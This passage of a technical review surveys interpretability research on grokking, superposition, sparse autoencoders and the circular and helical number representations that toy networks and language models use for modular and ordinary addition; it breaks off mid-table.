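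The picture of two separate circuits may also be too simple. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examines a network with 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 23 from 75% of the pairs. In its account, the memorising network already uses a disturbed version of the Fourier solution. Several frequencies grow inside each neuron, one of them fastest, and weight decay later prunes the others. The loss on unseen pairs fell sharply while the weights were still growing, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run the sum of squared weights had been falling since memorisation ended. The two networks differ in architecture and data, so both descriptions could be right. If they are, a rule such as "watch for shrinking weights" would not transfer even between two networks that both learn modular addition.

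The same experiment shows how a behavioural test can mislead. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it always gives the same answer for (x, y) and (y, x). With 75% of the pairs in training, roughly 70% of the unseen pairs are mirror images of training pairs. After memorising the training pairs, the network answered these mirror images correctly but failed on the rest. An accuracy score over all unseen pairs would therefore have greatly overstated how well the network generalised.

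### Predicting what a network learns first

With a good enough theory, developers could use the data, the architecture and the starting weights to predict what a network will learn next. These predictions could warn them of problems without a finished network to study. Two papers from 2026 make progress on this for group tasks.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, February 2026) studies networks that multiply a sequence of k group elements. It analyses two-layer networks whose weights start extremely close to zero. The neurons are nearly inactive at first, and each slowly turns towards the irreducible representation that would most reduce the remaining error, while the loss barely changes. Then some neurons grow quickly, the loss drops, and the remaining neurons compete to reduce the error that is left. The loss curve therefore looks like a staircase, with neurons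 turning towards a representation during each flat stretch before the next drop.

The theory also gives the order. Of the representations the network hasn't learned yet, the next is the one with the highest value of

s^(k+1) ÷ (C·n)^((k−1)/2).

Here s measures how strongly the encoding of the inputs contains the representation, n is the number of rows in its matrices, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it is complex. The permutations of five objects have, among others, the sign representation, with n = 1, and a representation made of four-by-four matrices. Both have C = 1, and both have s = 1 when each permutation is a separate symbol. For products of two permutations, the value is 1 for the sign and 0.5 for the four-by-four representation. For products of five, the sign's value is still 1, but the other falls to 0.0625. The network should therefore learn small representations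 first, and this preference should get stronger as the sequences get longer. Marchetti and colleagues regard this as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had failed to find, and suggest that the effect is hard to see in products of only two elements.

In the standard modular addition experiment, however, the formula gives every frequency the same value, because all the representations have n = 1 and C = 2 and the usual encoding contains them equally. The proof assumes no such ties. It can therefore predict an order when the encoding favours some frequencies, but it couldn't have predicted which five frequencies Nanda and colleagues' network would use.

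Random starting weights may instead determine what each neuron learns. In the June paper, He and colleagues analysed products of two elements and, for groups in which order doesn't matter, described how representations compete within each neuron. If the input and output weights are already aligned, the representation with the largest starting magnitude dominates and suppresses the others exponentially fast. Someone who knew the starting weights could then predict which representation each neuron would learn.

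For groups in which order does matter, He and colleagues found a tendency that seems opposite to the February result. When they trained a network on the permutations of four objects, larger representations ended up in a greater share of the neurons. A larger matrix has more entries, so a random start tends to give it more total weight, and training amplifies this advantage. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Marchetti and colleagues predict which representation comes first, while He and colleagues count how many neurons end up with each one, and their networks start differently. But a forecaster would first have to know which kind of start is closer to a real model's.

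Both theories also simplify ordinary training considerably:

| | Marchetti and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | every possible sequence | every possible pair |
| Neurons | polynomial of degree k | squaring |
| Starting point | weights vanishingly close to zero | random directions, very small outputs |
| Training | squared error, on all the data at once | directions first, then the overall scale |
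| Main assumption or approximation | active neurons stay with their representation | a simplified loss, close to the real one for a limited time |

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that a network trained with ReLU keeps its perfect accuracy when squaring replaces ReLU after training, while cubing reduces accuracy to 3.6%. Squaring is therefore a reasonable simplification of ReLU in the finished network, but this doesn't show that networks using ReLU and squaring would train in the same way.

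Training on complete data is a more serious gap. A network that trains on every possible input cannot grok, because there are no unseen examples. Marchetti and colleagues explain a delay before the training loss falls, whereas in grokking the delay comes after it has fallen. He and colleagues list training on part of the table, and grokking in particular, as an open problem. Their proof that the finished network gets every answer right covers only certain groups in which order doesn't matter, and they rely on experiments for the rest.

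The theory also doesn't yet predict what deep networks will learn. By Marchetti and colleagues' formula, a two-layer network with suitable neurons can add two numbers modulo 113 exactly with 336 neurons, but needs 315,392 to add ten. A recurrent network can add the numbers one at a time, so the number of neurons it needs doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. A deep network can combine pairs in parallel. Marchetti and colleagues show that these efficient solutions exist, but not that training will find them, apart from some partial evidence in recurrent networks. Language models are deep, so forecasting what they will learn would require this missing part of the theory.

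### Whether singular learning theory fits modular addition

Singular learning theory offers a measurement that doesn't depend on knowing the circuit. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, in which evidence gradually rules out parameter settings that fit the data badly. Its central quantity, λ, describes the region around a good solution, where the share of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If a single weight θ has a loss of θ², it must be within √ε of zero to keep the loss within ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of θ⁴, the limit is the fourth root of ε and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that more settings work almost equally well, so the solution is effectively simpler.

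One could therefore estimate λ during training to watch for a simpler solution taking over. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* mentions a study by its author and Nina Panickssery in which estimates of λ tracked the description length of the learned algorithm, both in modular addition networks that had generalised and in ones that had memorised. But the essay argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain what these networks do.

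The essay accepts the mathematics of Watanabe's singular learning theory. For a fixed network, the theory's predictions become exact as the amount of data goes to infinity. But a neural network has so many parameters that the amount of data needed for accurate predictions might be exponentially large. The singularities also have to be exact, and tiny imperfections, such as a network's approximation of a product, can destroy them.

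Modular addition is one of the essay's two main examples. Mean-field theory treats the network as a large collection of neurons. For networks trained with squared error, it predicts that each neuron's input weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the essay reports that experiments confirm this. The leading term in the theory's description of learning is then a fixed amount per neuron. That amount depends on the whole distribution and need not be rational, whereas singular learning theory requires a rational number and attributes the result to a single special region.

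If the essay is right, researchers can keep using the estimate of λ but should not treat its success as confirmation of the theory behind it. The essay calls such measurements "thermodynamic" and praises several by Timaeus, an organisation that works on singular learning theory. Its argument is a sketch that the author planned to develop, and it concerns Bayesian learning, which ordinary training only resembles. But it shows a use for algebraic tasks, because modular addition is simple enough for two theories of learning to make precise predictions that researchers can compare. An auditor still could not tell from an estimate of λ what a network had learned, since a simple solution can be harmless or dangerous.

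### What carries over to larger models

The sudden jump is the part of grokking least likely to carry over to language models. Even in small networks, it depends on particular training conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which changing the size of the starting weights could produce or remove grokking, including on non-algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharpness of the jump to a gap between two clusters of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. They expect language models to be different because spelling, grammar and arithmetic involve many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Language models are also usually trained on most of their text only a few times, so they have less chance to memorise everything before they start to generalise.

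Researchers have looked for grokking in language model pretraining and in multi-step reasoning. A late improvement there would be weak evidence of grokking, because a difficult skill may take a long time to learn. The efficiency account suggests a stricter test. The model should first master the relevant training examples while failing on new ones. Once it has generalized, it should lose the general skill if training continues on a small enough subset of those examples, and the subset size at which this happens should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

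Hidden build-up is more plausible in large models, since it doesn't require memorisation to come first. In the staircase theory, for example, it happens without any memorisation. Nanda and colleagues cite two findings from larger systems that fit the idea but don't establish it. Language models' scores on some benchmarks jump as the models get larger, while their prediction loss falls smoothly. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Researchers didn't follow a single circuit from its first traces to the behaviour it produced in either case.

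Induction heads are the closest precedent, because researchers used them to explain an abrupt change in the training of language models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to look for a known circuit in a new model, but the change was also visible in the models' behaviour, so the precedent doesn't show that the circuit would have given an early warning. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency could explain a related result, that in-context learning fades during long training without weight decay but remains strong with it, though they did not test this.

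The methods from modular addition could help settle this. If developers save checkpoints throughout a language model's training, researchers can identify a circuit for an ability once it has appeared, build a measure like restricted or excluded loss, and apply it to the earlier checkpoints to see when the circuit began to form. Doing this for a range of abilities would show how often internal signs appear before the ability does, and how much warning they would have given. It would take a lot of work, because the explanation of each circuit has to be good enough to support the measure. But another training run on modular addition cannot answer the question, since researchers already know that the build-up happens there.

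## Whether algebraic tasks teach anything about superposition

Researchers have to find the features a circuit uses before they can follow it through a language model's training. A Fourier transform was enough to find them in modular addition, but many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This matters for alignment because an auditor who wants to rule out a circuit for deliberate deception would like a complete list of the model's features. Superposition prevents the auditor from getting that list by going through the neurons one by one, which would work if every feature had its own neuron.

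### How a narrow layer holds many features

The standard account of superposition comes from toy networks, but they had no algebraic task. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each number is the strength of one feature. It is usually zero, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. If x is the list, the network computes

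h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature, Wᵀ applies the same weights in reverse, and b contains one constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features counting more.

If a network has three equally important features but only two dimensions, it cannot give every feature its own orthogonal direction. It can give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, or it can place all three directions at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5.

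Suppose the network learns the triangle, b is zero, and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. Before the ReLU, the three outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the list exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network recovers each active feature at half its strength.

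Interference therefore causes errors only when features are active together. If each feature is independently active on a share d of inputs, any two are active together on a share d² of them. The average squared error is (3d² + d³)/8 for the triangle and d/3 − d²/4 for a network that ignores the third feature and always outputs its average.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Error with all three at 120 degrees | Error with the third ignored |
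|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.00004 | 0.0033 |

The triangle is the better choice when each feature is active less than about 49% of the time, and at 1% its error is nearly 90 times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the two values of −0.5 would count as errors even when only one feature was active, and Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

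The trained networks behaved as this reasoning suggests. With 20 features and five dimensions, they represented only the five most important features when every feature was always active, and represented more as the features became rarer. In larger networks, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Other networks learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, so superposition can support some computation as well as storage. Some neurons in these networks responded to a single feature and others to several, much as researchers had seen in image and language models.

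Elhage and colleagues considered that resemblance the best evidence that their toy model was relevant. They expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be "too elegant to be true". Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others, reproduced the basic results.

### Whether modular addition meets the conditions

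Superposition helps when a network has more features than dimensions and each feature is rarely active. The Fourier features in modular addition are few and almost always active. For p = 113, the cosine of 2πka/p is never exactly zero, and the sine is zero only when a = 0. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied needed only ten of its 128 dimensions to represent the sum at its five frequencies. Overlapping these features would have saved space the network didn't need and caused interference on almost every input.

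Measurements by Nanda and colleagues support this. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the total size. When they removed those ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation. The neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, affect the scores only through the sine and cosine of that frequency. The other 79 neurons fall below the 85% threshold, but they may not combine several frequencies, since the formula could also fit them badly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also describes single-frequency neurons that together cover all the frequencies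 needed.

Some networks are less concentrated on a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained several architectures on addition modulo 97. In those without attention, the five strongest frequencies held only about three quarters of the Fourier energy (the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients) in the embeddings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that in modular subtraction, removing any group of frequency components, including those that look unimportant, hurts the network's performance. But a network can use many frequencies without superposition. Even all 48 frequencies for p = 97 would need only 96 directions, which would fit in an embedding as wide as Nanda's.

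Whether there is any superposition here also depends on what counts as a feature. A network that added modulo 3 on a single circle would place 0, 1 and 2 at 120 degrees to one another, like the three features in the toy model. One could likewise treat each of the main network's 113 input numbers as a feature that appears in a given position less than 1% of the time. By this count, the embedding packs 113 sparse features into about twelve directions, since it has only six noticeable frequencies.

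The two networks pack their features for different reasons, though. The toy network has only two dimensions for three features, so it places them 120 degrees apart, and their overlap causes interference. With a third dimension, it could recover all three perfectly. The addition network has 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, enough to give each number its own direction, but it places the numbers on circles because it uses the angles between them to add.

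An algebraic task could be redesigned to produce superposition by training one narrow network on many different groups, with an extra input symbol identifying the group. Each group's features would then be inactive on most inputs, and researchers would still know much of the structure to look for. Making the layers narrower without adding groups probably wouldn't be enough. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give features that occur together directions at right angles. Fourier features always occur together, so a narrower network might use fewer frequencies instead.

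### Features that need more than one direction

The more useful lesson from modular addition is that some features need two directions. In the superposition toy model, every feature is a single direction with a strength, which can't describe a position on a circle. On a clock face, for example, the direction from 6 to 12 measures height, but 2 and 10 have the same height. A second direction is needed to tell them apart, and neither coordinate means much without the other.

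Some structures need still more directions. To a good approximation, each first-layer neuron in the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where w = 2πk/p and φ and ψ are shifts that vary from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron with the same frequency, two numbers describe the input to all of these neurons, which gives the disc of the "clock" and "pizza" networks. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep the positions of a and b separate and need four numbers. The inputs then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for each number. A torus did appear in networks that received a and b side by side instead of added together. Four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation there, whereas in the disc networks two directions accounted for more than 99%.

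Someone who inspected these neurons one at a time, or looked for one direction per feature, would miss the shape. This also applies beyond algebraic tasks. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). An earlier version of that paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), cites the circles in modular arithmetic networks as prior work and proposes a version of the superposition hypothesis for multidimensional features. So modular addition was a known example for people who later studied language models, although Elhage and colleagues had also discussed multidimensional features in an appendix.

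### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of "latents", most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its latent. In a common version, training minimises

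(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the latents),

where λ sets the price of activity. If each true feature is one direction that is rarely active, the cheapest solution may be one latent per feature.

No finite number of latents minimizes the sparsity penalty on a circle, because each extra latent lowers it a little. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using the two nearest of several evenly spaced directions of length 1. The latents add up to 1.27 on average with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, and the lowest possible value is 1. A real encoder can only approximate this ideal, but training still favors using more latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on the points of a plain circle, and they "tiled" it in this way, with each latent responding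 to one arc.

The results could be hard to read in a modular addition network. On the circle with frequency 14, neighbouring numbers differ by 8, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. A latent for one arc might respond to 3, 11, 19, 27 and 35. A researcher who didn't already suspect a circle could easily take this for an arbitrary set of numbers.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar fragmentation in curved structures, such as one that represents years. Each latent covers a small region, but together the latents preserve the overall shape. This suggests addressing the fragmentation as Engels and colleagues did, by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shape.

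Even on ordinary one-directional features, toy data has given mixed results for these autoencoders. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture reported that a simple autoencoder had recovered known toy features almost exactly, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four newer types on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, one type recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three recovered almost none, despite good reconstruction scores. When some features were more common than others, the best type recovered 43%, and all four found mainly the most common ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that an autoencoder will often underestimate overlapping features or miss them entirely.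 In one of its examples, the autoencoder represents a feature of true strength 0.5 as stronger than one of true strength 1.

A good reconstruction score can thus hide a failure to find the true features, and researchers could see this only because they had chosen the features themselves. Networks trained on group tasks could provide a similar check for circular features, but few researchers seem to have used them to test sparse autoencoders or methods that split a network's weights into parts. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) does test a related method this way, one that looks for features that matter to the network's computation and interact with few others. It applies the method to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and labels the features it finds with short lists of frequencies.

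Simpler tools may be enough for these networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* separated the frequencies in a recurrent network with a standard matrix factorisation, in which pairs of directions matched single frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found their discs and tori with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. Such methods work well when a network has enough dimensions to keep its features separate, so their success here is little reason to expect them to work on a language model. Modular addition could still test whether a method recognises a circle, but a researcher can generate points on a circle without training a network. Training one is useful for this test only if the researcher also wants to know how the network uses the circle.

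### Interference weights and starting from a language model

Finding the right features wouldn't remove all the effects of superposition. In the three-feature example, the effective connections between features form the matrix WᵀW, with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. A network with a dimension for each feature would have zeros in place of the −0.5s. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls such connections interference weights. They really exist in the network, but only because the features share dimensions. A researcher who traces every connection in a language model would find them mixed in with the useful ones.

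*Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study that extracted features from a one-layer language model, had shown signs of this problem. To reproduce them, the researchers built a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. They could tell useful weights from interference by removing each weight in turn and measuring the change in loss. The histogram of weights resembled one for a feature in the language model that responded to Hebrew. When they trained two copies of the toy model from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated between copies. Comparisons of two language models had shown a similar pattern.

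The problem looked easier in this first toy than it is in a language model. For a language-model feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones couldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues therefore designed a second toy, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of useful connections. It reproduced the overlap, but they couldn't find a version that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to completion. They had also deliberately undertrained the first toy, because this matched the language model better.

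They used the first toy to compare rules that pick out the useful weights with little compute. Testing every weight directly is impractical in a large model, since ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Some of the rules looked promising, judging by how much of the useful effect on the loss they kept. They propose checking the rules next against exact measurements on a small number of weights in real models. They warn that all of this is preliminary, and they aren't fully convinced that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights.

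Olah and colleagues already knew that the pattern they wanted to explain occurred in a language model, so unlike researchers who start with modular addition, they didn't risk spending years on something found only in toys. Their toy also had a definite purpose, to help sort the weights of a larger model. But they adjusted its settings until its histogram looked right, and a different mechanism might produce a similar one, so the match is only modest evidence that they have found the cause.

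Algebraic tasks have the opposite strengths. Researchers didn't tune the modular addition networks to produce circles like those in language models, so the resemblance, discovered later, is less likely to reflect their choices. But a researcher who starts with a group has no assurance that a language model contains anything similar. Studying more groups adds to the list of possible structures without making it clearer which of them matter.

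The success of superposition toy models gives only limited support to algebraic ones. It is good evidence that a network with a few dozen dimensions can help researchers think about a difficulty in language models, and Sharkey and his colleagues say the toy models inspired their work on sparse autoencoders. But Elhage and colleagues gave their toy the conditions they believed language models face, many rare features and too few dimensions to hold them separately, and modular addition has neither. A funder impressed by that work has reason to support other toys that reproduce a known difficulty. Among algebraic tasks, this favours a study of a narrow network that has to learn many groups at once over another study of a network with more than enough dimensions for one group.

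## Whether language models contain the same algebraic structure

Language models aren't trained on group tables, but their training text is full of sums, dates and clock times. If they also use circular representations to add, a finding from toy networks has transferred in the most direct sense. Researchers have tested this mainly with ordinary addition of small whole numbers and with questions about days and months. Only the answers about days and months wrap around.

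### Waves in models that add

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as short questions, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raise the scores of every number close to the right answer, 108. Others raise the scores of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raises the scores of even numbers. When they rewrote these contributions as waves, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the long waves tracked the rough size of the answer.

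They tested whether the model needs the waves by removing them from the outputs of all attention and MLP layers. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the long waves and to 27.1% without the short ones. The mistakes also fitted the explanation. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

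The waves came from pretraining on text rather than from training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on the sums alone, it developed no waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. One reader of the blog post on convolutions had expected a network to learn ordinary addition using the sizes of the numbers, and the large network trained from scratch did roughly that.

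Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted without fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, they could see only the answers. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. This is weak evidence for waves, because a model that added column by column and missed a carry would also be off by 10.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

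Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model stores a number a as a mixture of nine quantities, namely a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair traces a circle as a increases, and combining one circle with the straight line given by a makes a helix. When T = 10, one full turn of the helix adds 10 to the number and leaves its last digit unchanged.

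They tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum a + b and saved its activations at a. Then they ran it with a different first number, pasted in the saved activations, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the score rose by 8.34 with the real activations, 7.21 with a reconstruction from the helix, 6.13 with one from the nine directions in which the activations varied most, and 3.09 with one from a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's result doesn't come merely from having nine quantities to adjust.

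The helix captures only part of how the model represents a number. It did worse than the directions of greatest variation when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers mainly computed the remainders. The models and methods differ, so both descriptions may be right, but if they are, attention and MLP layers divide the computation differently even between two language models.

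Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the clock algorithm. They have good evidence for its first and last steps but could not isolate the middle one, in which the model combines two helices into a third. Researchers disagreed about this step in toy networks too, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have since argued that the clock doesn't arise naturally even there. The evidence therefore supports the claim that language models add using circles, but doesn't identify the method they use. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer than in the other two.

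### Adding 36 and 59

The sum 36 + 59 shows how much the toy algorithm has in common with related algorithms in language models. The toy network for addition modulo 113 would also answer 95, since the sum is less than 113. On its circle with frequency 14, the number 36 is 52/113 of a turn from the start and 59 is 35/113 of a turn. Adding these gives 87/113, which is the position of 95. The network does the same on four other circles with different frequencies. None of the five circles corresponds to the last digit or the rough size of the number, because the network never received digits as input.

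On the helix, the circle with period 10 does correspond to the last digit. The number 36 is six tenths of a turn around it and 59 is nine tenths, which makes one and a half turns and ends at 5. The circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the one with period 5 that it is a multiple of 5. If a model scored candidates with the same cosines as the toy network and gave the four circles equal weight, the scores would be:

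| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 95 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The candidates 85 and 105 score almost as high as the right answer, 95, while its neighbours 94 and 96 score far lower. Periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat after ten steps, so only the circle with the longest period and the straight line can distinguish 95 from 85 and 105. The toy network doesn't have this weakness because its periods don't divide evenly into one another. A language model's periods come from decimal notation, which makes it prone to errors of ten.

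*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, does addition. Anthropic describes the method as finding features and then linking them into circuits. The paper reports two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that determines its last digit.

For 36 + 59, the last-digit path depends only on the 6 and the 9. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5, and compares this to a memorised multiplication table. The size path therefore needs only a rough estimate of the sum. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5, so the model needs no separate step for carrying the 1. An estimate of 89, however, would give the wrong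 answer, 85.

The split between size and last digit matches the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL well. But a table needs a separate entry for each of the 55 possible pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9, whereas the toy network handles all pairs with one rule, rotation. A table that small is easy to learn from text, and it works for 136 + 259 as well as for 36 + 59.

The method may explain some of the difference. Sparse autoencoders tend to cut circles into arcs, so a method that starts from separate features could make a rotation look like a table of cases. Researchers could check by moving the representation of 6 slightly along its circle. The answer should shift smoothly if the model uses a rotation, but stay at 5 until it suddenly switches if the model uses a table.

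### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules. They mainly studied Llama3-8B and reported similar results for Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and the much larger Llama3-70B. They covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do each operation. Many of them respond to a recognisable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Another kind responds when the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single neuron picks it out.

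Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. By this test, 91% of the important neurons in the middle and late layers implemented at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less.

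The rules also explain some of the model's failures. More of the neurons matched the problems it got wrong than the ones it got right, but together they contributed slightly less to the right answer. The researchers had first thought that the model might fail where too few rules applied.

They followed the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic to the final one. The rules accumulated gradually, and removing the relevant neurons destroyed accuracy at every stage. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced. This differs from grokking and fits the expectation that language models learn such skills without a sudden jump.

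Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier account incomplete. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts are more compatible than they look. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10). Its input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and 0.31 or less otherwise. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it implements the rule "the answer ends in 5". A plot of its activity would show this rule, even though its input is a wave with period 10. A neuron that receives the linear part of the helix could likewise look like a rule about size.

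How these components combine is still disputed. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the model first builds a single representation of a + b, which all later steps use. In the bag-of-heuristics account, many neurons contribute independently, and some respond to only one of the two numbers. GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong, which is easier to explain if it relies on many separate heuristics. But Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the list of heuristics is limited as evidence, because people chose which patterns to look for.

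### Days and months

The closest natural counterpart of modular addition is a question such as which day comes two days after Monday. After finding circles for days and months, Engels and colleagues asked models 49 such questions about days and 144 about months to test whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

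To test the circle for days, they replaced the model's representation of, say, Monday with the point for Thursday. They set everything else in that activation to its average over all the questions, so the model could not use another copy of the information. In the early layers, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

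Engels and colleagues found that the same models had only trivial accuracy on modular addition problems written in numbers, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7). The models can count forward from Friday but cannot apply the same operation when the question doesn't refer to a calendar. Their circle is therefore specific to the days of the week and is not a general mechanism for arithmetic modulo 7.

Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) raise doubts about this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Working mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, they moved the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in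 between.

The time of day had its own direction, almost at right angles to the circle. Clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. In a sentence about when a train leaves, moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbour barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it off the circle changed the hour by one to two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

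Most points on the circle have no meaning, which makes it less useful to anyone who wants to steer a model. The circle is no less similar to those in toy networks, though, because a network that adds modulo 113 also has only 113 positions and isn't trained on the numbers in between.

### What the causal tests measure

The main studies each report an impressive number, but the numbers answer different questions:

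| Study | Main model | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
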